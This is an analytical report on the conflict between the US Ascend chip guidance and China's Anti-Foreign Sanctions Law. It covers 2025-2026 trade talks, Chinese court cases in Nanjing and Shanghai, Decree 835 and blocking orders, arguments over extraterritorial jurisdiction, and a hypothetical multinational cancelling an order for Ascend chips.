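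After US and Chinese negotiators met again in London on 9 and 10 June, the United States began to trade away some export controls. It gradually lifted restrictions imposed through letters to individual companies, according to CISTEC's *米中協議の概要(8月中旬~9月中旬、マドリッド会合)* (2025), a summary of the talks from a Japanese centre on security-related trade controls. In mid-July it announced that it would license exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. These concessions let American companies sell more to China. Withdrawing the Ascend guidance would have been less attractive to the United States, because it would have helped Huawei compete with those companies abroad.

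On 13 September, the day before another round of talks opened in Madrid, MOFCOM began an "anti-discrimination investigation" into US measures on Chinese chips under China's Foreign Trade Law. The announcement covers the guidance, although the spokesperson's accompanying remarks referred only to tariffs and export controls in general. MOFCOM's *商务部:就美国对华集成电路领域相关措施发起反歧视立案调查* (2025) lists four groups of measures: tariffs, export controls issued since 2022, investment limits under the US CHIPS and Science Act, and the May 2025 "press release and guidance" restricting the use of advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend.

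The law allows China to respond to discriminatory trade restrictions with its own measures. China had used this procedure once before, against Canada, which had put extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars, steel and aluminium. *商务部双轨反制出击,对美芯片产业启动反倾销与反歧视调查* (蒋, 熊 and colleagues, 2025), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that MOFCOM found discrimination partly because Canada had aimed its tariffs only at China. After an investigation of just over five months, China imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on Canadian rapeseed oil, peas and other products, and 25 per cent on pork and seafood.

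By that standard, MOFCOM could easily find that the Ascend guidance discriminates. BIS limited it to chips from China and other arms-embargoed countries, and every chip it listed is Huawei's. The United States would presumably respond that it singles out these countries for national security reasons, but MOFCOM would decide the outcome of its own investigation. Even if the investigation doesn't lead to new tariffs, the Han Kun lawyers think Chinese companies could use its evidence in US lawsuits or in a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

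Such an investigation normally lasts three months, so MOFCOM would have ruled by mid-December 2025. The two governments reached a wider truce before then, and it is unclear whether MOFCOM ever issued a ruling.

### The November 2025 truce and the 2026 talks

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in the autumn of 2025, after their negotiators had worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur. In the truce that followed, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, an export control separate from the Ascend guidance. The rule, issued in September 2025, had automatically extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

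The suspension helped some companies in Huawei's position, because BIS would again have to list a subsidiary by name before the Entity List applied to it. It did not help anyone who wanted to use an Ascend chip, because General Prohibition 10 and the guidance stayed in force. The prohibition is in Part 736 of the EAR, and BIS did suspend some provisions there, but only those that the Affiliates Rule had added. Under the order, the Affiliates Rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

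The two presidents met again in Beijing on 14 May 2026. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, records US commitments from that meeting on a new Board of Trade and a new Board of Investment. On 4 June MOFCOM's spokesperson said the Board of Trade would discuss matching tariff cuts on products of equal scale, according to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism. There is no sign that the United States agreed to withdraw the Ascend guidance in exchange for anything.

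## China's threat of legal action and the dispute over jurisdiction

On 21 May 2025 MOFCOM, which had previously addressed only the US government, also warned companies. Its spokesperson said that anyone who carried out the US measures, or helped to, would be "suspected of violating" the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and would have to bear legal responsibility, according to the unofficial translation in Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens 'Legal' Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance on Huawei*. The ministry's wording was about as cautious as that of BIS, which had written that using the chips risks breaking US law.

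### What Article 12 forbids

China passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in June 2021. Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory restrictive measures that a foreign state takes against Chinese citizens or organisations. If someone does so and harms a Chinese party's legitimate interests, that party can ask a Chinese court to stop the conduct and award damages.

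The State Council, China's cabinet, issued implementing regulations in March 2025 as Decree 803. According to Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*, Article 17 lets officials summon an offender for an interview, order it to correct its conduct, and take other appropriate action. Article 18 repeats the right to sue. The law firm HSF Kramer adds that the government can put offenders on a list and impose countermeasures on them.

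Neither text defines "discriminatory restrictive measures", but Morrison Foerster thinks the term clearly covers export controls aimed at Chinese companies. The Ascend guidance would probably qualify.

What counts as assisting the United States is harder to define. Geopolitechs asks how anyone could tell whether a Chinese company stopped buying Ascend chips because a project was late or because it feared BIS. It also asks whether a company assists the United States by writing compliance with the guidance into its supply contracts, or merely by assessing its own legal risk.

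The question about risk assessments matters in practice because BIS told prospective users to ask their suppliers for proof that the agency had authorised a chip's production. A company in China that asks Huawei for this proof is doing what BIS recommended. Since April 2026, a new regulation on supply-chain security has given such companies a further reason to hesitate. It lets Chinese authorities act against anyone who gathers supply-chain information in China in breach of Chinese law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

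### The Nanjing settlement

A Chinese marine engineering company filed the first lawsuit under Article 12 in 2024. It had finished building equipment modules for a Swiss customer's ship on 7 June. Five days later the US Treasury, alleging that the company had provided services to Russia's military industry, added it to the list of Specially Designated Nationals, which generally bars Americans from dealing with those named. The customer then withheld a final payment of $11.86 million.

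The Nanjing Maritime Court arrested the ship in September but allowed refitting to continue. The Chinese company sued on 11 October, and the two sides settled 39 days later, according to *某海洋工程公司与S设备公司侵权责任纠纷案* (2025), the report in the Chinese courts' official case database (人民法院案例库). By then the customer had deposited 99.7 million yuan (about $14 million) to free the ship, and the court paid the settlement from that money. The report advises courts to press for mediation when a defendant has acted without malice and agrees to stop applying the foreign measure.

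The contract required disputes to be arbitrated in London, but the Nanjing court accepted the case as a tort, a civil wrong separate from breach of contract. Wolters Kluwer's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* discusses an article, reportedly by the judge Tan Xiaoqing, which treats the right to sue under Article 12 as overriding an agreement to arbitrate. The customer did not contest jurisdiction, so the court never had to rule on that question.

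The ship gave the Chinese company unusual leverage. Under Chinese maritime procedure, a court can arrest a vessel regardless of the contract's arbitration terms, as the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun explains in *A Preliminary Study of Dispute Resolution Practice under China's Anti-Sanctions Legal Framework*. A foreign cloud company with no assets in China would have less to fear from a suit over Ascend chips than a manufacturer with factories there.

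The customer could also comply with both laws, because the US Treasury licensed its payment to the court. A company would need comparable permission from BIS to buy Ascend chips.

### The Shanghai judgment

The Shanghai Maritime Court went further and decided a case under Article 12. In October 2022 a Hong Kong company shipped electronic goods from Shanghai to Panama with a Singaporean carrier. The carrier refused to issue a bill of lading, the document a recipient needs to collect the cargo. It issued one after the court ordered it to, but sent the goods back to Shanghai. The court awarded the shipper the full value of the goods, about 5 million yuan ($700,000), plus interest. The carrier did not appeal.

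China's Supreme People's Court, 最高人民法院 (2026), published the case on 24 June 2026 as one of its model maritime cases. The court called it the first judgment to make clear that the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is mandatory. Model cases do not bind other Chinese courts, but lower courts generally follow them.

Law firms disagree about who was under US restrictions. The Supreme People's Court's introduction to the cases says only that the carrier cited another country's unilateral sanctions. HSF Kramer and Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first court decision rejecting compliance with foreign sanctions as a defence* describe the Hong Kong shipper as the target. Morrison Foerster, which cites the full judgment, reports that the company on the Entity List was the manufacturer, the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, and not the shipper, its Hong Kong subsidiary.

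Morrison Foerster's version is more convincing. The firm relied partly on other public sources to identify the parties, whom the court had anonymised, but its account fits an earlier report of what appears to be the same dispute. *Shanghai maritime court's practices reveal China's effort defending national sovereignty and interests* (Global Times, 2025) describes the company on the US list as a major Chinese security technology firm. If Morrison Foerster is right, a plaintiff can win under Article 12 even when the foreign measure targets someone else, so a reseller of Ascend servers, and not only Huawei, might be able to sue.

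The carrier sent the goods back because some were bound for Venezuela and Nicaragua, which it considered high-risk under US sanctions, and the shipper would not identify the final users. The bill of lading also let the carrier return cargo if the shipment created risks. The court rejected these justifications. Although no US authority had ordered the carrier to do anything, the court held that refusing to perform the contract out of fear of US penalties amounted to implementing the US measures or helping to implement them.

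The bill of lading specified Singapore law as well. The court found that this term was not validly part of the contract, and that Chinese law had the closest connection with the dispute. It added that the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law would override even a valid choice of Singapore law. The court did not need this last point to reach its result, which is a reason for some caution about it, although the Supreme People's Court chose to publicise it.

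This case comes closer to the Ascend guidance than any other Chinese court case so far. BIS runs the Entity List under the same regulations, and the carrier was reacting to a Chinese technology company being on that list.

### Decree 835 and the first blocking order

In April 2026 the State Council issued Decree 835, on improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. It lets the Ministry of Justice identify a foreign measure as improper, and nobody may then implement the measure or help to implement it. According to Reed Smith, officials must consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an "appropriate nexus" with the foreign country, and whether the measure harms China's interests or Chinese parties. They can also consider anything else they deem relevant.

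The decree created a Malicious Entity List for foreign organisations and individuals that promote or help implement such a measure. China can freeze their assets in the country, restrict their trade and investment, and fine them. It can extend these penalties to companies they control. The government can also order a particular company not to comply with the foreign measure.

The ministry first used the decree on 15 May 2026, against the European Union. The European Commission was investigating subsidies to Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and had reportedly demanded information from Chinese banks. China prohibited everyone within its borders from helping with the investigation.

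MOFCOM had issued its first blocking order on 2 May, under separate rules issued in 2021. The order forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. The 2021 rules focus on foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries. That description fits well when a Thai company refuses to buy Huawei servers because of BIS, but not when a Chinese company refuses to buy them at home. Article 12 could still cover the Chinese company's refusal.

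Companies have brought other private suits. Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled energy company, is suing the Chinese subsidiaries of two US banks for about $40 million that the banks froze or handed over under US sanctions. The chipmaker Wingtech is seeking about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) from its Dutch subsidiary Nexperia and Nexperia's managers, who followed orders from the Dutch government and a Dutch court.

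These cases and orders all concern other foreign measures. There is no known Chinese penalty, blocking order or lawsuit against a company for following the Ascend guidance. Morrison Foerster's survey of the 2026 cases lists none, and neither does Stephenson Harwood's *Sanctions, export controls and other trade restrictions* (August 2026). However, officials could have summoned companies for interviews without announcing it, so the public record may understate the pressure.

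### Whose law may reach abroad

In its statement of 21 May, MOFCOM argued that the US measures violate international law and the basic norms of international relations. Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025) also reports the complaint that the United States was depriving other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI. The ministry had already objected to US interference with Chinese companies using Chinese chips in China.

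A state can normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do abroad. Many states also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. Under the protective principle, a state can regulate foreign conduct that threatens its security or basic functions, such as spying or counterfeiting its currency.

The United States bases its claim to jurisdiction over Ascend chips on the American technology used to make them. The European Community objected to a similar claim in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality.

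Territory and nationality give the United States jurisdiction over part of what the guidance covers. It can forbid anyone to use an Ascend chip in California and forbid Americans to use one anywhere. It can also attach conditions to exported chipmaking equipment, and a foundry that buys the equipment can be expected to know about them. A Chinese bank that runs a 910C in Shenzhen has much weaker ties to the United States. It isn't American, it is using the chip in its own country, and it has probably never agreed to any American conditions.

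To claim jurisdiction based on effects, the United States would have to show that the bank's computing causes substantial harm in America. It could argue that each sale helps Huawei pay for its next chip and so strengthens a strategic rival. But that reasoning would let a country regulate the customers of almost any successful foreign competitor.

The United States has a better argument under the protective principle, because BIS justifies its chip controls partly by the military uses of AI. The argument is persuasive for a company that trains models for China's armed forces. But the guidance also covers civilian users, and the bank's fraud-detection software is not an obvious threat to US security. China's case is therefore strongest for ordinary commercial use inside China.

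The United States could answer that states have wide freedom to legislate about conduct abroad unless a specific rule forbids it, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. Showing that the US rule conflicts with international law would also do little to help a company facing penalties, because American courts apply a clear statute even when such a conflict exists, and Congress has written the ban on dealing with unlawfully exported items into the export-control statute.

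China's law also applies abroad. Article 12 binds organisations and individuals wherever they are, according to HSF Kramer, and in the Shanghai case the court applied it to a contract between a Hong Kong company and a Singaporean one. That dispute had strong links to mainland China, since the goods left from Shanghai and one defendant was based there. China would have a weaker claim over a Thai company that cancels an order with a Malaysian reseller, because it would have to base that claim on Huawei's losses in China, which is an effects argument of its own.

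Unlike the US controls, a law like Article 12 applies only after another state has acted. But China has also tried controls much closer to the American kind. In October 2025 MOFCOM announced licence requirements for certain foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended the requirements the next month, during the truce with the United States. Announcing these rules made it difficult for China to argue that a country may never regulate foreign goods because of the technology used to make them.

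### A company that cancels its order

A multinational with operations in China can be subject to US and Chinese law at once. In a hypothetical case, a European carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary orders a system with 384 Ascend 910Cs from a Chinese reseller in April 2025. In June, before delivery, the carmaker cancels the order because of the US guidance and tells the reseller why.

The cancellation removes most of the risk under US law. If the subsidiary had accepted and used the system, BIS could have pursued it under General Prohibition 10, unless the subsidiary obtained permission or showed that BIS had authorised the chips' production.

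In a US court, the carmaker could also have argued that Chinese law left it no choice, a defence known as foreign sovereign compulsion. Geopolitechs cites a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C producers, in which a US appeals court deferred to MOFCOM's account of Chinese law. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2018 and held that such an account deserves respect but does not bind American judges. The appeals court ruled for the producers again in 2021. The carmaker would have a harder time than the vitamin C producers, because the US government would invoke national security. Article 12 also doesn't require anyone to order Ascend chips.

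If the subsidiary cancels the order, it takes on the risk under Chinese law. The reseller can sue for breach of contract and rely on Article 12, and Huawei might sue for its own losses. Officials can summon the subsidiary and require it to correct its conduct, which might mean reinstating the order. A judgment would be easy to enforce because the carmaker has factories and bank accounts in China.

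Its best defence would be a genuine commercial reason, such as late delivery or software that did not work. The message to the reseller has largely ruled that out, and having mixed motives did not protect the Shanghai carrier. A contract clause allowing cancellation because of export controls might not help either.

The subsidiary could instead say that US law required it to cancel. Stephenson Harwood advises companies to distinguish what foreign law requires from what they do out of caution, which can help them avoid unnecessary cancellations. The Entity List, for example, does not prohibit all business with a listed company, so the Shanghai carrier may have gone further than US law required. But Article 12 has no exception for actions that foreign law does require, so showing that the guidance applied to the order would strengthen the case that the subsidiary carried it out by cancelling.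 The Wingtech case may show how Chinese courts treat companies that obey binding foreign orders, but it was still pending in August 2026.

Force majeure, the defence that an unforeseeable and insurmountable event prevented performance, looks weak too. Zhong Lun describes a case in which a Chinese court rejected this defence because the defendant could have paid by converting yuan into dollars inside China. The carmaker could say it did not foresee the guidance in April, but nothing physically prevents it from taking delivery in Shanghai. But Chinese courts do not always reject defences based on sanctions. One accepted that a bank had grounds to freeze a listed customer's account.

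China allows exemptions under some of its other rules. Chinese parties can ask MOFCOM for permission to disregard a blocking order, and White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* describes a similar exception under Decree 835 for parties that get the Ministry of Justice's approval. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has no waiver procedure, according to Geopolitechs. China is not known to have issued an order against the Ascend guidance, so the subsidiary would apparently have no exemption to request, but the reseller could still sue it.

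A settlement may therefore be the subsidiary's best option. The subsidiary could compensate the reseller for its losses without taking or using the chips, which would reduce the claim in China. It would have to structure the payment carefully, since BIS might object if it looked like a disguised payment for the chips.
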